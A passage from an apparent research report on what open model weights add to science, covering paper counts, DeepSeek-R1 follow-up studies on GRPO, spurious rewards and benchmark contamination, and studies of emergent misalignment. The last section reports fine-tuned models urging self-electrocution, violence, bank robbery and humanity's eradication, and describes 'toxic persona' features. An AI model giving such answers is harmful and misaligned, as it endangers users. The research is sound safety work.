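- On 14 January, it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every version of them that customers have fine-tuned.

A university group can no longer start fine-tuning OpenAI's closed models through this service. Other companies still sell hosted fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's service had the same 512-megabyte limit per file and included open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which Microsoft can offer because their weights are public.

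The figure of 67 per cent depends on what developers' services offered at the time. If researchers carried on with the same projects, more of those projects would need open weights in 2027 than in 2025, because one company had withdrawn a product. Developers could also lower the figure by offering more. Anyone repeating the count should therefore state which service they used for comparison, and on what date.

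### Who wrote the papers

Of the papers, 87 per cent had authors from universities or other educational organisations, 50 per cent had authors from companies, and about 35 per cent had authors from both. An American organisation had an author on 65 per cent of the papers and a Chinese one on 38 per cent, including 12 per cent with authors from both countries. Britain and Canada came next, with 6 per cent each.

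Academics publish much more than companies do, and Miller and colleagues give this as the likeliest reason for academics' high share of these papers. The shares also resemble those for AI research in general, so they don't show that open weights mainly help academics. To show that open weights bring new people into the field, we would need to know whether these authors could have done comparable work without them, and some of the companies, such as Nvidia and Meta, train large models of their own.

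In a much larger count, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list every model used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Their comparison of countries offers some evidence on who gains from open-weight models. In 2025, a country where the share of papers using open-weight language models was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, about 32 per cent higher GDP per person. The link between GDP per person and the use of closed models was weaker.

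This is only a correlation, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, but it fits poorly with the idea that open weights mostly help those with the least money. A likely reason is the cost of hardware, which API customers don't have to buy. Use of the larger open models is also more concentrated among institutions. On a scale from 0 (all institutions use a type of model equally) to 1 (a single institution accounts for all the use), Dong and colleagues put open models above 70 billion parameters at 0.90 in 2026, compared with about 0.82 or 0.83 for both small open models and closed models.

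### From kinds of research to amounts

The share of research with open models that needs weights can't be worked out from this study, because it gives no separate figure for papers that only prompted a model. The 299 papers left out of the 557 include some of these, but also others that merely mentioned a model or matched the search by accident. The remaining 258 papers are 46 per cent of the total, but that is not the share of research with open models that needs weights.

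The search may have favoured papers that need weights. Papers that study Llama's internals are likely to name it in the title or abstract, while papers that use it to sort survey answers may name it only in the methods section. Miller and colleagues saw no reason to think that the papers they missed used models differently, which seems optimistic. Their search found 748 papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with at least two citations. Dong and colleagues, who read the full texts, found 15,126 papers in the ACL Anthology alone that had used Meta's models, mostly Llama. Their count runs to June 2026 and has no citation minimum, which explains part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a factor of twenty.

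The choice of models leaves other gaps. The newest family in the sample came out in April 2024, so the study misses the work that followed DeepSeek-R1. None of the eight families came with its training data, so the study also misses fully open models, such as Pythia, and the research they make possible by letting researchers trace a model's behaviour back to that data. The study also could not cover companies' unpublished work with open models.

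The sample also gives limited evidence of how much research a single release adds. Of the 100 GPT-2 papers, 49 needed weights, and some of these appeared years after the model's 2019 release, including prefix-tuning in 2021 and FlashAttention in 2022. If Meta had never released Llama 3, many of the 50 papers that needed its weights could probably have used Llama 2 or Mistral instead, perhaps with weaker results, but the study was not designed to measure how many.

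Newer studies measure how many papers used open-weight models, but not how many needed them. Dong and colleagues found that 53.6 per cent of the language-processing papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8 per cent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many used both. The most popular open models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all of science and found 157,446 that had used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. Most used several model families, often to compare them, and in 2026, 87.2 per cent of those papers included an open-weight family. Papers that used only one family are more informative, because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of these used an open-weight family, and half of those used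 Qwen.

Dunivin attributes the recent growth mainly to good Chinese models rather than a general preference for openness. Llama's share of the single-family papers fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026. After allowing for date and field, researchers at Chinese institutions had about twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model, but they were no more likely than others to choose an open-weight model from outside China. Many researchers who use open weights may therefore just want a good, affordable model. The CSET sample contains only 17 papers on Qwen models, and a new sample collected in the same way would probably contain far more.

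A third study, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to measuring the need for weights. It examined 522,248 papers that cite large pretrained models of any kind, including image and biology models. It sorted them into papers that only cite a model, papers that use one unchanged, and papers that customise one by fine-tuning or similar methods. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40 per cent of cases and closed models in 18 per cent.

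If these percentages describe the same set of papers, scientists modified an open model in about three in ten cases. This is only a rough guide to how often science needs weights. It may be too low because it leaves out researchers who examined a model's activations without changing anything, or too high because it includes some who could have fine-tuned through an API. It also mostly reflects image models, which made up 62 per cent of all use, compared with 25 per cent for language models. Between 2020 and 2023, the use of closed models grew much faster than that of open ones, though from a low base.

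None of these studies combines a representative sample with a judgement about what each project needed. A new study could do so, because Dunivin has released the data behind the count of 157,446 papers, and Miller and colleagues have released their annotations. A government agency could draw 500 of Dunivin's papers at random and have people record the least access that each project required and the oldest open model that would have been good enough. This would take about as much reading as the CSET team has already done, and it would provide an estimate of the share of published research that needed model weights.

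## DeepSeek-R1 and the research that followed its release

DeepSeek released R1, one of the best-known open models, on 20 January 2025, too late to be included in CSET's count of papers. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, four months earlier, but had not explained how it trained the model. DeepSeek published both R1 and its training method. Over the next six months, outsiders rebuilt part of R1, challenged DeepSeek's account of why the training worked, and found that some of their own results held for only one family of models.

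### What DeepSeek published and what it kept back

DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also released R1-Zero, an experimental version trained purely by trial and error, and six smaller models distilled from R1. To distil them, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated. The smaller models mattered to researchers because R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's sample instructions for running it are for 16 data-centre chips.

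The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the training formula, the scoring rules and the order of the training stages. It also describes two approaches that failed, which other groups could therefore avoid trying. One scored each step of the model's working separately, and the other searched through possible solutions as the Go program AlphaGo searched through moves.

DeepSeek released the code that runs the finished model, but not its training code or the web pages and e-books on which it had trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1 started from. In a revised version of the paper, DeepSeek promised the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data but left a placeholder where the link should be. The version that Nature published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, points to samples of the data and to the training questions.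 According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also responded to reviewers by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall, worked at Hugging Face, which had already spent months rebuilding R1 using the original report as a guide.

### How group relative policy optimization works

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards success. It works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Each round of training has four steps:

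1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero.
2. A program scores each answer, giving 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the right format.)
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The result is the answer's "advantage".
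4. The program adjusts the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

In symbols, answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ has the advantage *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each difference squared is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average of these squares, or 0.5. Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the two correct ones and less likely to write answers like the two wrong ones.

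If only one of the four answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each wrong answer's about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every difference from the average score would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Training on a problem with GRPO therefore helps only if the model can already solve it sometimes.

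To keep the training stable, a cap limits how far one update can raise or lower an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs much less memory and computation than proximal policy optimization, an older method. The older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead, which makes it much more practical for a university lab with a few chips.

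According to the revised paper, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek had shown it no worked solutions. The model began to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches, and at one point started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies on its own. To make R1 itself, the company added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

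### Rebuilding R1 from the outside

Hugging Face's *Open R1* was a public project to fill in what DeepSeek had left out. The team planned to repeat the distillation first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole training sequence from base model to finished model.

Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025, when it published 350,000 verified solutions generated by R1 and a recipe for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The trained model scored 52.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It was also slightly ahead in science and coding, but 4.5 points behind on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. So outsiders could repeat the distillation without DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Hugging Face lists neither of the other two steps as complete.

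Hugging Face also reran DeepSeek's tests on all six distilled models. Its scores on MATH-500, science questions and coding were within 2.5 points of those DeepSeek had reported. The AIME 2024 scores differed more, with the 70-billion-parameter model scoring 63.0 instead of 70.0. Hugging Face thinks this is probably because DeepSeek had not said how many answers it sampled per question on each test, and scores are unstable on a test with only 30 problems. Running this check required either the distilled models themselves or an API that offered them.

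### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In the same month as R1's release, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, showed in *s1* that a good base model needs little distillation. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's closed Gemini model answer them through its API. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long Gemini solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these questions and solutions took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

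The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and then to 56.7 per cent with a technique the team named budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop working on a problem, a program replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. The gain from this technique amounts to two problems out of 30, which is weak evidence on its own.

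The choice of questions seemed to matter more than the number. The model scored 36.7 per cent when trained on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 53.3 per cent but took more than fifty times as much computation. The team's automatic grader marked only about 54 per cent of Gemini's answers in the final set as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training data, and that their examples merely activated this ability.

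DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 per cent when it was distilled from R1 instead. The s1 model did about as well after seven chip-hours of training to copy a stronger model as DeepSeek's did after a large reinforcement learning run. The comparison is rough because s1 began with a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, but it helps explain why distillation became so popular with small groups.

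### Permission to copy a model's answers

DeepSeek explicitly allows distillation. Its licence covers the weights, and DeepSeek announced on the day of release that API customers could use R1's answers to fine-tune other models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, by contrast, restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competing models.

A small model in a university laboratory may not count as a competitor under a closed model's terms, but those terms can still cause problems later. If a researcher publishes a thousand of the closed model's answers as training data, a start-up that uses them takes on any legal risk attached. DeepSeek permits training on R1's outputs, so Hugging Face could publish 350,000 of R1's solutions for anyone to build on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team later replaced its Gemini solutions with ones from R1. The new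 version, s1.1, performed better.

This benefit comes from the licence rather than the weights. DeepSeek could have let customers train on its API's answers while keeping the weights private, and a developer can release weights under a licence that forbids distillation. Estimates of the benefit of open weights should count permission to use the weights separately from permission to distil, especially because accusations of unauthorised distillation became part of the dispute over Chinese models in 2026.

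### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Three months after R1 came out, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University challenged DeepSeek's explanation of its results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities or only made them better at using those they had. The researchers let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure, called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts, shows what a model can do at least occasionally.

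The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given dozens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Training made correct answers more frequent on problems the base model could already solve, but it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it reinforces answers that the model already produces.

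A model with 128 attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems, those that a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests and guessing hardly helps. They also calculated how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and found that the base models could already have done so.

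Most of this work needed model weights. The group compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with GRPO and released, including SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO. It could not have done this with OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI did not release the weights of o1 or its base model. The group's main experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than R1, and longer training of a larger model could have a different effect. The group limited its conclusion to current methods.

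DeepSeek's revised paper is partly compatible with this result. It notes that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says their inclusion was unintentional. To test whether its method was only bringing out reasoning copied from o1, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. That makes copying from o1 an unlikely explanation, but the base model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally.

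*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) showed a way past the limit. Its method first identified the problems that a model almost never solved, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Scores rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, this result is consistent with another finding by Yue and colleagues, that distillation can give a model abilities it lacked. DeepSeek's claim still needs qualifying, because reinforcement learning alone, at least in the forms that outsiders could test, mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

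### Random rewards that seemed to work

Later in 2025, *Spurious Rewards* reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores for its answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the scores reflected correctness, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Under GRPO, a randomly scored answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the model should on average learn nothing. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained this way improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen model, most of Qwen's gains disappeared.

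Shao and colleagues attributed the result to the cap on how much one update can raise a word's probability. The cap is relative to the current probability, so a 20 per cent cap lets a word with a probability of 1 per cent rise only to 1.2 per cent in one update. A word at 90 per cent never reaches its cap, which would be 108 per cent. Over many updates with random scores, this imbalance could favour whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen's mathematics models often reason in a style that resembles computer code, which seems to help them.

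Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group led from Fudan University, suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen had seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60 per cent of each question and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
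| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could reproduce much of the older tests but none of the questions published after its release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60 per cent of each question's text. This is hard to explain unless the questions, and probably the solutions, were in the training data. Alibaba had not published that data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer this from the model's behaviour.

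They then repeated the random-reward experiment, and MATH-500 scores rose again for Qwen but not for Llama. Rewarding Qwen for its own most common wrong answer also helped. Part of the apparent improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B getting used to the chat format in which it was given questions. Before training, it scored much higher without that format.

To rule out memorised questions, the group wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, with random numbers and operations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The model rewarded for correct answers even surpassed what the base model had achieved in 16 attempts. That is some evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion, although they allowed their base models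 128 attempts or more.

Wu and colleagues concluded that memorised questions, rather than Qwen's skill at mathematics, explained the gains from random rewards. They showed convincingly that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but not that this fully explained the gains. Random rewards failed on long arithmetic problems, which were new to Qwen, but this may be partly because long arithmetic benefits less than competition mathematics from a better style of reasoning.

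The argument continued into 2026. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's word choices are, without teaching it anything about the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar gains from incorrect rewards in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models, and takes this as a sign that Qwen3, too, had seen test questions. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause as undecided, citing other researchers who found gains outside the Qwen family and think that strong models simply tolerate bad rewards better.

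In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, a fully open model, and trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the main pretraining and the other from the later stage known as mid-training. The results differed. Which answers happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, so it must have come from something the model picked up between the two checkpoints. This comparison was possible because OLMo's developers publish intermediate checkpoints. They also publish the training data, so anyone who suspects that OLMo has seen a test question can search the data for it.

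### Results that depended on Qwen

The contamination also casts doubt on studies beyond the random-reward experiments. Wu and colleagues list several in which researchers improved Qwen2.5 with unusually little information: a handful of labelled examples, unlabelled questions, or rewards for the model's own confidence. These methods often failed on Llama and OLMo, so the researchers could have been measuring a peculiarity of Qwen2.5's training data.

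Some results on Qwen avoid this problem. Yue and colleagues used some of the compromised tests, but their example of a base model overtaking its trained version came from Minerva, which the two smaller Qwen models could hardly recite. The s1 team removed test questions from its own thousand examples but could not remove them from Qwen's earlier training, so s1's scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are harder to interpret. Its gain of about ten points on a set of PhD-level science questions doesn't depend on those two tests. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 75 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 80 for o1, so leaked questions from older competitions are unlikely to account for R1's performance.

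Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers use new tests and, where possible, more than one family of models. Adding a Llama model to an experiment with a small Qwen model takes little extra work, and in this case it would have revealed the problem immediately. Researchers are still tempted to rely on one family, given how popular Qwen remained in Dunivin's count for 2026.

### What the weights added and what the paper added

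R1's weights were only partly responsible for the research that followed the release. The table shows whose weights each project started from and what the project took from DeepSeek.

| Project | Weights it started from | What it took from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Open R1's 7B model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1's answers and the distillation recipe |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Nothing at first; R1's answers for s1.1 |
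| DeepCoder-14B | DeepSeek's distilled 14B Qwen model | Weights and GRPO |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and trained versions of them | GRPO and the claim to test |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | GRPO |

All five projects needed an existing model's weights, and four used weights from Alibaba or Meta. Only DeepCoder, a coding model, was built directly on a model DeepSeek had trained. Open R1 needed R1's answers, which DeepSeek's API could also have supplied, but Hugging Face needed the distilled models' weights to check their scores.

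If DeepSeek had published the paper but kept R1's weights private, Yue's and Wu's groups could have done nearly the same experiments. If it had released the weights without the paper, outsiders could have distilled R1 and studied its activations, but they would have had to guess how DeepSeek trained it, as they were already doing with o1. If Alibaba and Meta had kept their models closed, most academics could have done little with the published recipe, because they had no other capable base model to try it on.

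GRPO also spread to other developers more through the paper than through the weights. Besides its use in academic projects, Alibaba and Mistral reported in 2025 that they had used it commercially, Alibaba to train Qwen3 and Mistral, in modified form, to train its reasoning model Magistral. Mistral's changes included discarding groups in which every answer had earned the same score, since such groups provide no training signal. Both companies had strong base models of their own and needed only the method. DeepCoder's developers used both the paper and the weights, applying GRPO to a model already distilled from R1. Yue and colleagues described the result as the most powerful open coding model trained this way.

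An estimate of counterfactual benefit should therefore give R1's weights less credit than the volume of research after January 2025 suggests, and give the weights of Qwen and Llama more. It should also consider whether the findings held up. A count of papers that needed Qwen's weights would include those that credited a new training method for results that came from memorised questions, and would count the papers that corrected them as a further benefit.

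## One finding studied through an API, with open weights and inside a laboratory

Most of the research that followed R1 required access to a model's weights, but the study of emergent misalignment began without it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers discovered it in 2025 through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Within months, other groups were studying it in open-weight models, and OpenAI was studying it in its own models. Because they all studied the same effect, comparing their results can show what each level of access adds.

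### The discovery

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

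The researchers had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The researchers had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6 per cent is the fairer estimate.

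Two controls helped narrow down the cause. GPT-4o did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, and the misalignment largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The code itself therefore can't be the whole explanation. What the training answers imply about their writer's intentions seems to matter. The researchers could run this causal experiment through an API alone, because they only needed to change the training data and read the model's answers. They could not see what had changed inside GPT-4o.

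Betley's group also tested open models, and the effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A group that had worked only with that model could easily have overlooked the effect or attributed it to clumsy fine-tuning.

### Finding a direction in a small model

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) set out to produce the effect in small models that were easy to study. They replaced the insecure code with bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

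They also found that very little of the model had to change. They left the original weights alone and trained one small add-on, a rank-1 adapter, for a single table of weights. The adapter consists of one column and one row of numbers, which multiply to give a correction for the whole table. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for the effect in the activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they used a simple method:

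1. They collected answers from a misaligned model and sorted them into aligned and misaligned ones.
2. They recorded the activations for each answer and averaged them within each group.
3. They subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned average.

The result is a list with one number for each activation in the layer, which makes 5,120 numbers for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Researchers call such a list a direction because adding it to the activations shifts them in a particular way. When Soligo's group added this direction to a normal model's activations, the model became misaligned.

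To remove the direction, a program measures how far the activations point along it and subtracts that much. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (2, 1), and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The program therefore subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Repeating the measurement on these new values gives zero, so nothing is left along that direction. The rest of the information in the layer is unchanged.

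Doing this made many different misaligned models better aligned, not just the one the direction came from. This suggests different kinds of bad training data change the model in much the same way. None of this work was possible through OpenAI's API.

### OpenAI's study of its own models

OpenAI published its explanation in June 2025, the same month as the two open-weight studies. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began with experiments that an API customer could also have run. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Every subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

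Other experiments needed access that customers don't have. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests and found about as much misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. In its private reasoning, which OpenAI could read in full, the model sometimes described itself as playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

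OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder to examine GPT-4o's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a direction that tends to correspond to something people can recognise, such as sarcasm. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from activations GPT-4o produced on some of its own training text.

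The researchers compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They added each one separately to the normal model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

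This suggests a plausible explanation for the whole effect. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

The feature may be useful as a warning sign. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 0.1 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that a fault in its model is easy to detect and fix. Nobody outside the company could repeat the analysis on GPT-4o, but researchers could check whether other models worked in the same way.

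### Checks and complications in 2026

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's method on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already published. It found similar features. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up one of these features made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning any of the four models on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. This is good evidence that OpenAI's result isn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

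They then tried to find out where the features came from. The developers had not disclosed the models' training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from an open collection of web text instead. The documents that activated the features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. OpenAI had seen something similar when it trained GPT-4o on errors made by people. Neither result shows which training documents gave rise to the features, and this cannot be determined from a substitute collection.

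Two other studies support the idea that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards. Nadaf, an independent researcher, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice before any harmful fine-tuning, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. The activations differed along a small set of directions that was similar across four subjects. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference.

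That result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the same intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf's experiments also failed to reproduce the contrast with the control that defined the effect in GPT-4o. The versions of this smaller model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Although the expected contrast was missing in its answers, Nadaf detected a slight difference in that direction in the first step of training.

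Model size may explain this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models. To count as misaligned, a model trained on insecure code had to do significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both runs, and they were among the largest models tested, with 671 and 235 billion parameters. Three others met it in one run. Turner's and Vetter's groups found that bad advice works on much smaller models, but researchers had no reason to try bad advice until somebody had noticed the effect with code.

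Schreiber and Goldstein's study also shows directly how access affects what researchers can learn. With the open models, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was measurable. Stopping early would therefore avoid most of the misalignment while the model still learned most of the task. They had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they could not see when its misalignment began and could only train it more gently, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

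Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. According to Domingues and colleagues, competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, which makes them hard to test against one another. The reported rates of bad behaviour also depend on the questions and the judge. To make the results comparable, the group fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. An outside group can run this kind of comparison only on models it can fine-tune repeatedly under identical settings. Even so, the group fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset.

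### What each level of access contributed

| Level of access | Does the effect exist? | What causes it? | Does it hold in the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through an API | Yes. Betley's group discovered it in GPT-4o | Controls show which aspects of the training data matter | Testable only in models the developer offers for fine-tuning |
| Open weights | Yes, though insecure code has little effect on many smaller models | Researchers can also find and remove directions, and see when the effect begins | Testable up to the best open-weight model |
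| Internal access | Yes, including after reinforcement learning and without safety training | The same analysis on a closed model, with its training data at hand | Testable in any model, if the developer chooses to do it and publish the result |

Open weights contributed little to the discovery itself, which researchers made by fine-tuning a capable closed model through an API and choosing their controls well. Open weights might have led to it eventually, but the open models that respond consistently to training on insecure code are very large. This case is evidence against the claim that safety research depends on open weights. However, such research is becoming harder to do through an API because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

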